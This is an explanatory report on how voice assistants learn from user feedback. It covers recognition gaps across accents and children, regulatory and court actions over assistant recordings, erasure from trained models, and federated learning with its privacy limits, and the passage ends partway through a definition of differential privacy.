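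Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and counts only the thoughtful one's preferences as real. The user goes through a series of items, such as videos. Each is worth v to the thoughtful self until it has had enough, and q is the probability, after each item, that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, the impulsive self moves on to the next item without thinking. On average, this gives:

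Items consumed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The last term is the time spent on items that the thoughtful self didn't want. With invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more tempting has this effect:

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
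| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | −0.5 |

Use rises steadily while the user benefits less and less. In the last row, the thoughtful self sees that visiting isn't worth it and stops, so the real figure falls from over seven items to none. A company that tested each change for a week would see only improvements until people quit. The same could happen with a smart speaker that starts another podcast episode whenever one ends.

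Choices can differ from preferences for reasons other than impulse. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts what people choose with what they would choose if they had enough information, better options and enough self-control. People using voice assistants often lack the information or the options. They may not know that an answer is wrong, or they may settle for pop music because the assistant keeps mishearing "Imagine Dragons". Habit also affects choices, as when someone asks for the same playlist every morning because it's the only name they can remember at that hour.

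Behaviour is still some evidence of what users value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) argue that some actions are stronger evidence than others, and that a system should weight them accordingly. Pressing "like", for example, is better evidence than a click. By the same reasoning, an assistant should give much more weight to "No, I said Taylor Swift" than to a user letting a song run for 30 seconds.

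The objection has little force for much of what people ask of an assistant. People rarely set an egg timer on impulse and regret it later. Someone who asks for the kitchen light has already said what they want, so success depends almost entirely on whether the light came on. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this kind of case. In their model, longer use does mean happier users when the impulsive self plays no part. The objection is stronger when the user leaves more of the choice to the assistant, as with "play something relaxing" or "order some paper towels".

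But a simple goal doesn't guarantee a good label. Annotators compared the labels that Park and colleagues derived from rephrases with the original interpretations. In one media domain, 82 of the new labels were better and 3 were worse. In device control, where users' goals are among the clearest, 9 were better and 14 were worse, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Accents that assistants recognise poorly

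All these labels depend on the assistant recognizing speech correctly, and it makes many more errors with some groups than with others. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, measured this gap at Amazon using requests from the United States. They had no demographic data on individual speakers, so they used ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. For the category with the largest gap, which the paper doesn't name, the word error rate was 41.7% higher than elsewhere. When they instead grouped speakers by the sound of their voices, they found a tenth of the population for whom the error rate was 65% higher than for everyone else.

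Less than 1% of the training data came from the ZIP codes with poor recognition. Sending more recordings from these areas to human transcribers won't fully solve the problem, because three people transcribing the same request produced three different transcripts 26.2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for other speakers.

Poor recognition also distorts the rephrase pairs, because a pair needs a second request that works. Suppose that two groups each make 1,000 requests, and everyone whose request fails tries once more:

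| | Well-recognised group | Poorly recognised group |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 50 | 150 |
| Retries that work | 80% | 30% |
| Usable pairs | 40 | 45 |
| Failures that yield no pair | 10 | 105 |

The second group has three times as many failures but supplies almost the same number of pairs. Its members may also learn to avoid the requests that fail, or stop using the assistant, which would hide the problem further.

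Dheram and colleagues tried two corrections on a newer model, whose gap was 56.3% to begin with:

| Change to the model | Gap in error rate | Errors, poorly recognised group | Errors, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | – | – |
| More training data from the affected ZIP codes | 46.2% | 5% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Telling the model which group the speaker is in | 38.5% | 10% fewer | 1.6% more |
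| Both | 40.0% | 9% fewer | 1.6% more |

The extra data came with machine-made transcripts, so nobody had to listen to more recordings. Giving the model information about the speaker's group worked better than adding this data, and combining the two brought no further gain. Each method narrowed the gap but made the system slightly worse for other users, and more than two thirds of the gap remained even with the best version.

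Newer speech recognition hasn't reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems recognised worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it grew again with the most recent releases. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps look larger than they are for most speakers, but it doesn't explain why they persist. Metzger and colleagues blame the standard tests, since only 12 of developers' 61 published evaluations of these systems considered accent at all.

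Models that take in and produce speech without a separate transcription step have a similar problem. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that two commercial models answered about 94% of questions correctly when they were spoken in a General American accent but only 88% and 90% when they were spoken in a Mandarin accent, which is nearly twice as many errors.

### Children and shared devices

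Children's speech is even harder to recognise. In *CHSER* (2025), a speech recogniser got 30.5% of the words wrong across several collections of children's speech. Re-ranking its candidate transcripts with a simple language model reduced this only to 29.2%, though always picking the best candidate would have given 17.7%. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) found especially high error rates for younger children and for single-word utterances. Feedback such as "stop", "no" and "yes" is a single word, so a system that misrecognises a child's request may well misrecognise the complaint too.

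Children also tend to share a speaker with the rest of the family, so personalisation depends on telling voices apart. In *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021), Tan, Yang and colleagues trained a small model for each household to do this. On Amazon's own data, it cut the equal error rate (the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common) by 49.2%. But *Graph-based Multi-View Fusion and Local Adaptation* (2022) notes that speaker identification usually works less well for under-represented accents and age groups. The people worst served by a default that suits the majority may therefore also benefit least from personalisation.

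### The same behaviour from different people

A signal can also mean different things in different groups, even when the system records it perfectly. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined two weeks of Bing searches by 4 million people. By the usual behavioural measures, older users looked much more satisfied than younger ones. But a page usually counts as satisfying if the user stays on it for at least 30 seconds, and a slow reader may stay that long on a useless page. Older users also made more searches to find a specific website, which are easy for a search engine to get right.

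To make a fairer comparison, the researchers kept only searches for a particular website, in which people of all ages had typed the same words, seen the same results and apparently wanted the same page. Most of the difference disappeared. Older users were still slightly more satisfied, but there was no gap between men and women. An assistant's maker could likewise compare defect rates for identical requests from different groups.

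The method kept only 1.2 million of 32 million results pages, under 4%, and excluded searches that only one group makes. If an assistant served older people badly because they ask for different things, this comparison would miss it. Mehrotra and colleagues also used two broader methods that control for less.

Audits like this require demographic information about users, which Amazon had to guess from ZIP codes. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands and report their own age, gender, ethnicity and first language. Developers can use the recordings to check how accurately speech is transcribed for each group, but not whether defect labels are equally accurate, because the recordings don't include people's reactions to a response.

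### People who refuse data collection

Some people are missing from the data by choice. Until March 2025, Amazon offered a setting that kept Alexa customers' voice recordings off its servers. SecurityWeek reports that under 0.03% of customers used it. The setting worked only in English, in the United States and on three Echo models, so the low figure doesn't show that hardly anyone objects to sending Amazon their recordings.

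Amazon moved those customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings". But Alexa uses saved recordings to tell members of a household apart, according to The Independent, and Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* warns that deleting recordings and transcripts may limit personalisation and stop some features from working. As with surveys, weighting can't make up for people who supply no data. In the invented example, a Pink Floyd fan who keeps no history with Amazon would keep getting Taylor Swift.

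## What have regulators and courts said about training on assistant recordings?

Most of the choices people now have over an assistant's recordings date from 2019, when journalists reported that employees and contractors were listening to the recordings. Regulators and courts have repeatedly considered these recordings since then but have decided little about their use in training. The best-known American cases ended in settlements, which are not findings of liability, and the main ruling that touches on training is about what Amazon told its customers.

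### The 2019 disclosures

Bloomberg reported in 2019 that thousands of Amazon workers reviewed Alexa recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023). In July 2019, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reviewed more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings and found 153 that should not have been made because nobody had said "Okay Google". The journalists played one recording to a couple, who recognised their son and grandchild, according to PPC Land's *Google seeks approval for $68 million voice assistant privacy settlement* (2026). Google replied that its language reviewers heard only 0.2% of audio snippets. Later that month, the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard confidential conversations recorded by Siri.

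The listeners were annotators, who checked whether the assistant had transcribed and understood people correctly. All three companies changed their rules within months:

| Company | Changes in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Let customers opt out of human review, and later let them have recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months |
| Google | Paused human review, then limited it to users who had confirmed that they wanted to take part |
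| Apple | Suspended human review, then limited it to users who opted in and to its own employees; stopped keeping audio by default |

These changes restricted human listening more than they restricted what software could learn. Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri, including transcripts from people who hadn't opted in. Most methods for learning from feedback, including Amazon's feedback interpreter and its rewriting system, need only text, so Alexa can learn from a rephrased request without a person listening to it.

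### The US case against Amazon

In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon over Alexa on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection law. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon by default kept their recordings and transcripts forever, even if a child hadn't used Alexa for years. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and its accompanying rule allow a company to keep a child's data only as long as it reasonably needs the data for its original purpose.

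The government also alleged that Amazon misled people who asked it to delete recordings. Until mid-2019, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcript, which its staff could use to improve its products. Customers had no reason to suspect this, because both the "play" button and the text disappeared from their screens. Amazon also failed to delete all location data from the Alexa app on request. It discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly marked it as fixed that October, and was still finding new deletion errors in early 2022. For about a year, about 30,000 employees had access to Alexa recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it.

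Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to their requests, let parents review the recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition and language processing. The government had good answers to the first two reasons. Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to respond, and parents can supervise a child without a permanent archive. The government's complaint answered the third only by asserting that Amazon didn't need to keep recordings indefinitely to keep improving Alexa.

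Amazon's own research gives that assertion some support. Ponnusamy and colleagues built Alexa's rewriting system from three months of logs, and Fan and colleagues used one month for their search system. But speech recognition handles children's speech badly, and companies have less of it to learn from. That could justify keeping a child's recordings for longer than an adult's, but it's hard to see how it could justify keeping them forever.

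Three FTC commissioners singled out Amazon's third reason. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, which two colleagues joined, Bedoya (2023) wrote that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law" and directed the warning at every company gathering data for large language models. The warning applies only to practices that are already illegal. COPPA limits how long companies can keep data on children under 13, but the government didn't accuse Amazon of breaking the law by keeping adults' recordings indefinitely by default. Its charges about adults mainly concerned staff access to their data and deletion requests that Amazon hadn't honoured.

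### What the settlement lets Amazon keep

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the Department of Justice, a federal court then entered the agreed order, which made it binding. But no judge decided whether improving an algorithm can justify keeping recordings.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to identify child profiles unused for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child returns. Amazon must also honour deletion requests. Once it has deleted data, it can't use that data to create or improve any "Data Product", which includes models, other tools and anything inferred from the recordings, but it can keep using data products it created before the deletion.

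If Amazon trains a speech recognition model in February and a parent deletes a child's recordings in March, Amazon can keep using that model but can't use the recordings to train a new one in April. The definition seems to cover labels as well. If the feedback interpreter marked one of the child's turns as a defect in February, Amazon could apparently keep that label after deleting the transcript, because Amazon inferred the label from the transcript.

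The order also doesn't cover recordings and transcripts that Amazon can no longer reasonably link to other personal information. If Amazon had already removed everything that tied a transcript to an adult, the order wouldn't require Amazon to delete it when that person later asked. Audio of a child's voice counts as personal information by itself, so this exception leaves children with more protection than adults.

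The FTC was stricter with Ring, Amazon's home camera business, in an action it brought the same day. Fortune's *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons* (2023) describes the Ring order as "algorithmic destruction", meaning the company had to destroy algorithms as well as data. The FTC had previously imposed similar orders on Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Kurbo. The same remedy would have been much more disruptive for Alexa, because children's transcripts could have influenced models that served millions of other people. Whatever the reason for the difference, the Alexa order let Amazon keep most of what it had already learned from the disputed data.

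### Lawsuits over accidental recordings

Users have also sued Apple, Google and Amazon, mainly over false activations, in which a device mistakes some other sound for its wake word and starts recording.

| | Apple | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | $95 million settlement | $68 million settlement | Partly dismissed in March 2026 |
| Class status | Settlement class | Settlement classes of device buyers and of people recorded by mistake or whose recordings went to outside reviewers | Registered users' class claim dismissed; three other people have individual claims |
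| Finding of liability | None | None | None |
| Ruling on training | None | None | Amazon disclosed that it used recordings to improve its services |

Apple agreed to its settlement in January 2025 but denied wrongdoing. The claims covered Siri devices, including iPhones and Apple TVs, from September 2014 to December 2024. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019, but it can keep models already trained on them.

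The Google case came closer to the question of training. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that the plaintiffs alleged devices could start recording without a wake word partly to collect data for improving speech recognition. This would be much worse than an occasional mistake, but no trial tested the allegation, and Google denies wrongdoing. The court had allowed device buyers to sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition. It had refused to certify two other classes, one of users recorded by mistake and one of users whose recordings had gone to human reviewers. The refusal kept those users from suing together as those classes, but it didn't decide whether Google had acted lawfully.

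The settlement also pays people outside the buyers' class, though not much. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers should get roughly $18 to $56 each and people in the privacy class $2 to $10, while the lawyers get $22.7 million plus costs. Judge Beth Labson Freeman approved the settlement in October 2026 as fair to the people it covered, but she did not decide whether Google could train on their recordings.

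### The ruling in the Amazon case

In July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik allowed Alexa customers who had registered a device to sue Amazon as a nationwide class under Washington State's consumer protection law. The customers argued that Amazon had used accidental recordings for its own commercial benefit without telling or paying them, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by their lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow.

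Lasnik dismissed that claim in March 2026. He found that Amazon had "clearly and repeatedly" told customers that it kept recordings and used them to improve its services (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The plaintiffs objected that Amazon had also used the recordings for products other than Alexa, but Lasnik pointed out that Amazon's notices referred to its services in general.

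The ruling is a win for Amazon, but a narrow one. Lasnik assumed for the purposes of the ruling that Amazon's notices about keeping and using accidental recordings had been misleading for some of the period, and that Amazon had broken its promises about deletion. The claim still failed because the plaintiffs couldn't connect these problems to any harm they had suffered. None of them said they had tried to delete a recording, no human had reviewed their accidental recordings, and they offered no evidence that they had read the notices. Someone who had relied on Amazon's promise and asked for a deletion that never happened would have a stronger case. The plaintiffs have asked Lasnik to reinstate the class claim. Amazon's opposition of 15 May 2026 is the latest step listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

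The rest of the case is about people who live with an Alexa that someone else registered. Lasnik reasoned that people who speak to Alexa on purpose consent to being recorded, since it can't work otherwise, but that people recorded in a false activation were talking to someone else in the room. He also rejected Amazon's claim that its terms bind everyone who uses a customer's device, because using an appliance doesn't make someone a party to the buyer's contract. Three people can therefore pursue wiretap claims over accidental recordings, but a fourth can't because he had authorised his wife to register their Alexa for both of them.

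These claims could affect training because federal wiretap law prohibits both unlawful interception and the use of a communication that one knows was unlawfully intercepted. If a jury decided that Amazon's accidental recordings broke the law, training on them might be a separate violation. The plaintiffs would first have to show that Amazon intercepted the conversations intentionally, which Amazon denies. Lasnik left that question to a jury, noting that Amazon sold the devices knowing they would sometimes record by mistake.

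Accidental recordings are rare relative to the number of times a device listens for its wake word, but more common as a share of all recordings. An Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wrongly wakes about once per million checks, producing two or three accidental recordings a month. But it records only when it wakes, so about 1 in 100 of its recordings is accidental. A random sample of 10 million recordings would include about 100,000 accidental ones, unless engineers filtered them out. Up to 15% of the recordings that VRT NWS reviewed were accidental, but those came from a different assistant and may not have been typical.

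Even if the three plaintiffs win, other household members may find it hard to bring similar claims. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), Lasnik refused to let unregistered users sue as a class because they had no method for counting the unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person.

In another case, Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Illinois certified a class of 1.2 million Alexa users who accuse Amazon of unlawfully collecting biometric voice data. A ruling against Amazon could make it harder to tell household members apart, which is necessary for personalisation on a shared speaker.

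### Amazon's 2025 change of settings

On 28 March 2025, Amazon withdrew "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that let a few Echo models turn speech into text on the device and send Amazon only the text. Amazon told customers that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that relied on its cloud's processing power.

That explains why requests have to reach Amazon's servers, but not why the audio does. The old setting already sent the text of each request, and a large language model can work from text. Amazon may have had other good reasons that it didn't give in its notice, such as better speech recognition in the cloud or the cost of maintaining a separate system for the very few customers who used the setting.

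Alexa+ customers can still choose not to save recordings, have them deleted after a set period, or delete them by hand. They can also opt out of human review. None of these settings keeps the audio on the device. If a customer chooses "Don't save recordings", Amazon deletes the audio after handling the request, which limits later training on it. But an engineer can tell from the transcript alone whether someone rephrased a request, so customers who want to limit training also need to know what happens to the text.

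### European data protection rules

In the Washington case, Amazon benefited greatly from having told customers what it might do. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), notice alone isn't enough. A company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and can't reuse it in ways incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how closely that use relates to the original purpose, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible effects on people, and the safeguards in place.

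Giving someone a weather forecast and training a model on their request are separate purposes. European regulators have long considered "improving users' experience" too vague to count as a specified purpose without more detail. The broad reference to "services" that helped Amazon in Washington would therefore probably count against it in Europe.

A company also needs a legal basis for each purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, discussed the options in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants and in related guidance:

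| Legal basis | Can it cover training? |
|---|---|
| Contract with the user | Usually not; it covers carrying out the request, but not improving the service in general |
| Legitimate interests | Possibly, if training is necessary and people's own interests don't outweigh the company's |
| Consent | Yes, if it is informed, specific and freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give |

A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent to take information from a person's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service they requested. The Board applies this rule to smart speakers. In its view, a company therefore generally needs consent to train on recordings from these devices, rather than relying on legitimate interests, which would be the most convenient basis because the company wouldn't have to ask anyone. The guidelines are the regulators' reading of the law, and a court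 could disagree.

Consent is especially difficult to get from bystanders. A guest hasn't accepted the owner's settings, and someone whom the device records by accident may never find out. The Board advises companies that discover an accidental recording to delete it unless they have a valid legal basis for keeping it. According to PPC Land, VRT NWS found that Google had kept and analysed recordings even after discovering they were accidental. If a guest later wants their recordings deleted, the company might have to recognise the guest's voice to find them, and the GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify people.

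Regulators have barely tested these rules on assistants. After the 2019 disclosures, Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings over Google's human reviewers, and Google agreed to suspend their work across the EU for at least three months. The proceedings dealt with people listening to recordings and didn't decide whether software could learn from them.

### Erasing data that a model has learned from

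The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on, or when the company no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. The company has to delete the recording if it has no other legal basis for keeping it, but it is less clear what should happen to a model already trained on it.

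The answer depends partly on the kind of model. Alexa's Markov chain, for example, is built from counts, and engineers can subtract from a count. In the example by Ponnusamy and colleagues, three sessions led Alexa to rewrite "stickable me" as "Despicable Me". If users had their sessions deleted and Amazon recalculated the chain, the score for that rewrite would change like this:

| Sessions left | Score for the rewrite |
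|---|---|
| All three | 2/3 |
| One successful session deleted | 1/2 |
| Both successful sessions deleted | 0, so Alexa stops making the rewrite |

This removes each person's contribution completely, but Amazon would need to know which sessions belonged to whom. Removing names from the logs protects people if the data leaks, but it can also prevent Amazon from finding their data when they ask to have it deleted.

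Each example used to train a neural network slightly changes numbers that millions of other examples also change, so engineers cannot simply subtract its effect. They can retrain the network from the beginning without the deleted data, which works but takes a lot of computation. They can reduce the computation by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. But each model then learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the finished model to behave roughly as if it had never received the data, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of the data's influence.

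A recording can also affect models that weren't trained on it directly. In the speech recognition system by Tulsiani and colleagues, for example, the student model learned from the teacher model's transcripts, so retraining the teacher without one person's recordings wouldn't change the student. Training on the device would keep recordings off a central server and leave the company with fewer to delete, but the shared model could still retain something from those recordings.

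In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that storing numbers instead of recordings does not automatically make a model anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, either directly or by querying it. A speech recognition model that has learned how people generally pronounce "Olympia" might pass this test, but a language model that can repeat a customer's address from an old request would not. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase part of the training data or, in serious cases, the model itself.

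Users would have great difficulty checking whether a company had complied. The FTC complained that Alexa customers had no way to find out whether Amazon had deleted everything they asked it to. Checking whether a model still contains something it learned from their recordings would be much harder, and users would probably have to rely on a regulator or an outside auditor with access to the model and its training records.

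## Can an assistant learn from feedback without collecting recordings?

Google and Apple have both published methods for learning from what happens on people's phones while the audio stays there. Some use the same kinds of feedback that Amazon takes from Alexa's logs, such as when a user tries a request again. These methods reduce what a company keeps on its servers, but the devices still record people, and Google got its best results by adding audio it had collected in the usual way.

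### Google's three training methods

Google says it trains most of its speech models by conventional learning, which uses stored recordings. The other two methods keep less:

| Method | Where the audio is | How long it stays there | Who can listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional learning | Google's servers, with the user's consent | Google stores it | Human reviewers annotate a portion |
| Federated learning | The user's device | Up to 63 days for "Hey Google" | Nobody at Google |
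| Ephemeral learning | The short-term memory of Google's servers | A few minutes at most | Nobody |

Google uses ephemeral learning when speech recognition runs on its servers and the audio has to go there anyway. A training algorithm learns from the audio while it is in memory, and Google deletes the audio within minutes. This limits what a data breach could expose, but Google still receives the recording, and the model keeps what it learned. Quick deletion also limits which feedback could be useful. If a user rephrases a request 20 seconds later, the first recording could still be in memory, but a complaint the next day would come too late.

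### A federated round, step by step

In federated learning, the company sends the model to the phones instead of collecting the audio. Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022), in *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*, describe how Google did this for the model that listens for "Hey Google":

1. The server picks 400 phones that are charging, idle and on an unmetered connection, and that have recordings to learn from.
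2. It sends each phone the current model and instructions for training it.
3. Each phone trains its copy on its own recordings, making up to 640 small adjustments.
4. Each phone sends back its adjusted model, without any audio.
5. The server combines the changes from all 400 phones and updates the shared model.

A model is a long list of numbers, and combining the changes mostly means averaging them. If one of the numbers is 0.50 and three phones change it to 0.56, 0.48 and 0.52, the average change is +0.02, so the new value is 0.52. The "Hey Google" model had about 320,000 numbers and needed up to 2,000 rounds, which took about a week.

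### How near-activations teach "Hey Google"

The "Hey Google" detector can activate by mistake, and it can also miss people who say the phrase. Server logs are little help with these misses, because a phone that didn't activate sent nothing to the server. Google therefore has phones save near-activations, which are sounds that almost triggered the detector.

According to Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*, this setting is off by default. If a user turns it on, the phone saves up to 20 near-activations a day, recordings of real activations, up to the first 20 words it hears, and data on how successful the interaction was. It deletes all of this within 63 days.

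Since nobody at Google can listen to the recordings, the phone has to work out which ones contain "Hey Google". A model trained on Google's servers supplies a provisional label, and the phone checks whether the circumstances support it. Someone who says the phrase again a few seconds later, for example, was probably missed the first time. To find out how reliable such clues are, Hard and colleagues had 117 people listen to 11,908 recordings from their own phones:

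| What happened | Label it supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The detector didn't activate and the user didn't try again | Not "Hey Google" | 91% |
| The phone didn't recognise the voice, and the user tried again | "Hey Google" | 88% |
| The phone didn't recognise the voice, the user didn't try again, but the detector's score was very high | "Hey Google" | 89% |
| A larger model on Google's servers accepted the recording | "Hey Google" | 99% |

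The phones ignored recordings that met none of these conditions, which removed 60% of the training data. The most accurate clue is available only when the phone has sent audio to Google.

In A/B tests, the federated model trained on the remaining data had 8.6% to 11% fewer apparent false activations than a model trained on Google's servers. The filter's contribution is unclear, because a federated model without it had 7.4% to 9.9% fewer, and filtering made results worse in offline tests. Combining federated and server training reduced apparent false activations the most, by 19% to 23%, though that test ran a month later. These figures are estimates based on how people interacted with Assistant after it activated.

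The privacy benefit is also mixed. Near-activations never reach Google, but the phone would not need to save them without this method. Many must come from people who weren't talking to the phone, including visitors who don't know about the setting, and the phone may not show that it is storing audio.

### Google's study of user corrections

People who dictate text often fix mistakes by hand, and these corrections seem to give a speech recognition model the right answer without separate labelling. In *The Gift of Feedback* (2023), Zhou, Ding and colleagues tested this at Google with federated learning. Each training example contained the audio, the original transcript and the final text after any edits.

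The researchers first trained the model on every edited transcript, and it quickly became much worse. They concluded that many edits had changed the message instead of fixing an error. For example, someone might dictate "see you at six", get a correct transcript, and then change "six" to "seven". Training on that edit teaches the model to transcribe "six" as "seven".

The researchers then chose 241 new or trending words that the model was likely to get wrong, such as the footballer's name "Mbappé". The phones trained the model only on edited transcripts that contained at least one of these words. The model stopped deteriorating, and its word error rate on test sentences containing the chosen words fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

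However, the overall error rate rose from 4.4% to 4.6%, because learning the new words made the model worse at ordinary speech. An earlier simulation had shown how severe this forgetting can be: training only on rare words cut errors on those words by 31% but more than doubled errors on one of the general tests. One remedy is checkpoint averaging, which averages each number in the newly trained model with the same number in the original. The researchers also tried giving rare words more influence:

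| Version of the model | Overall error | Error on targeted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on corrections | 4.4% | 17.5% |
| Trained on filtered corrections | 4.6% | 16.1% |
| Averaged with the original after training | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Averaged with the original after every round | 4.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistakes on rare words count more | 4.4% | 16.0% |
| Phones with rare words take part more often | 4.6% | 15.8% |
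| The same, averaged after training | 4.5% | 15.9% |

The targeted test used synthetic speech, with four or five sentences per word, so it doesn't show how well the model would recognise these words when real people say them in noisy rooms. Only about 100 of the 241 words appeared in training, or nearly 150 when phones with rare words took part more often. Training corrected all the test errors for most words that appeared at least 100 times.

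User corrections helped less once the model had been updated with newer data from Google's servers. That data alone lowered the targeted error to 16.6% and the overall error to 3.5%. Adding corrections, with server training alongside to prevent forgetting, then lowered the targeted error to 16.1%. That was a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on the older model.

Edits failed as labels because they record what the user wanted to write, while the model has to be trained on what the user said. They failed even though an edit looks like very strong evidence of an error, since the user has seen the transcript, rejected it and typed a replacement. The method worked only after people supplied a list of likely errors by hand. Alexa's rephrase pairs have the same weakness when users change their minds, but Amazon was able to have annotators check a sample. Zhou and colleagues had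 to infer what was wrong with the edits from the model's behavior.

Genuine corrections can mislead too. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) explains that Apple was wary of using manual edits to measure accuracy because they cover only the errors that users notice and fix.

A later Google study reduced the targeted error further, to 14.9%, with overall error still at 4.4%. Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning of Large ASR Models in the Real World*, rejected edits that changed a word's length too much, such as "covert" to "covertcovid". They then weighted each correction by the words in it:

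Weight = sum over corrected words of (1 − accuracy) / frequency

Each word's weight is the old model's error rate on that word divided by the word's share of all corrections. A word that makes up 1% of corrections and is recognised 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. A word that makes up 0.1% of corrections and is recognised 20% of the time gets 0.8 / 0.001 = 800. This weighting produced most of the improvement, but it also means that one mistaken edit to a rare word can do a lot of damage.

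### What a model update can reveal

Federated learning keeps the audio on the phone, but the update the phone sends back depends on that audio. In *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2023) used such updates to reconstruct one-second commands such as "yes" and "stop". Their program starts with made-up sound features, calculates the update they would produce, and adjusts the features until that update matches the real one. It then converts the features into audio.

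A speaker verification model matched 90.5% of 400 reconstructed recordings to the original speaker, but only 2.5% when the keyword model used a different standard way of representing sound. The researchers also made the task easier by using updates from a single recording and a single training step, whereas Google's phones train on many recordings before sending anything. The study shows that keeping audio on the phone isn't enough to keep it private, but it doesn't show that Google could reconstruct what its users said.

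An update can also reveal facts about the speaker. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, trained three speech recognition models on one recording per person and tried to identify the person's characteristics from the resulting changes to the models. They could tell native from non-native English speakers 80% to 100% of the time, and men aged 18–24 from men aged 35–44 at least 94% of the time. They guessed gender correctly only 46% to 64% of the time. The samples were small, with 70 men in the age test, and everyone in these tests read the same sentence.

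Al-Ali and colleagues think accents leak because unfamiliar speech changes the model more, and in more distinctive ways. After they trained one model on 137 recordings covering ten accents, their success at identifying each of those accents fell from at least 90% to no more than 20%. Accents the model hadn't learned remained easy to identify. People whose accents an assistant recognises poorly may therefore also get less privacy from federated learning.

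These attacks assume that the server follows the rules and only studies the updates it receives. *TIGER* (2026), which examines how updates can reveal text, notes that a dishonest server could extract much more by altering the model it sends out. Phones might be able to detect this.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this simplified example, A and B share the number 20, A and C share 35, and B and C share 50:

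| Phone | Real change | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 20 + 35 = 59 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 20 + 50 = 37 |
| C | 1 | 1 − 35 − 50 = −84 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The server gets the right total but can't determine what any phone contributed. If a phone disconnects halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel out, so a real system needs a way to recover. It also needs enough phones to connect at the same time. Paulik and colleagues describe secure aggregation as optional in Google's system and say that Apple's system adds noise to updates instead.

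Even a total can reveal something about one person if their data is unusual enough. If only one phone in the group has recordings of a rare surname, a change that helps the model recognise that name must have come from that phone.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the result. Each phone's update is first scaled down if it exceeds a maximum size, then mixed with random noise. Formally, a training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only by one user's data, and for any set of possible results R:

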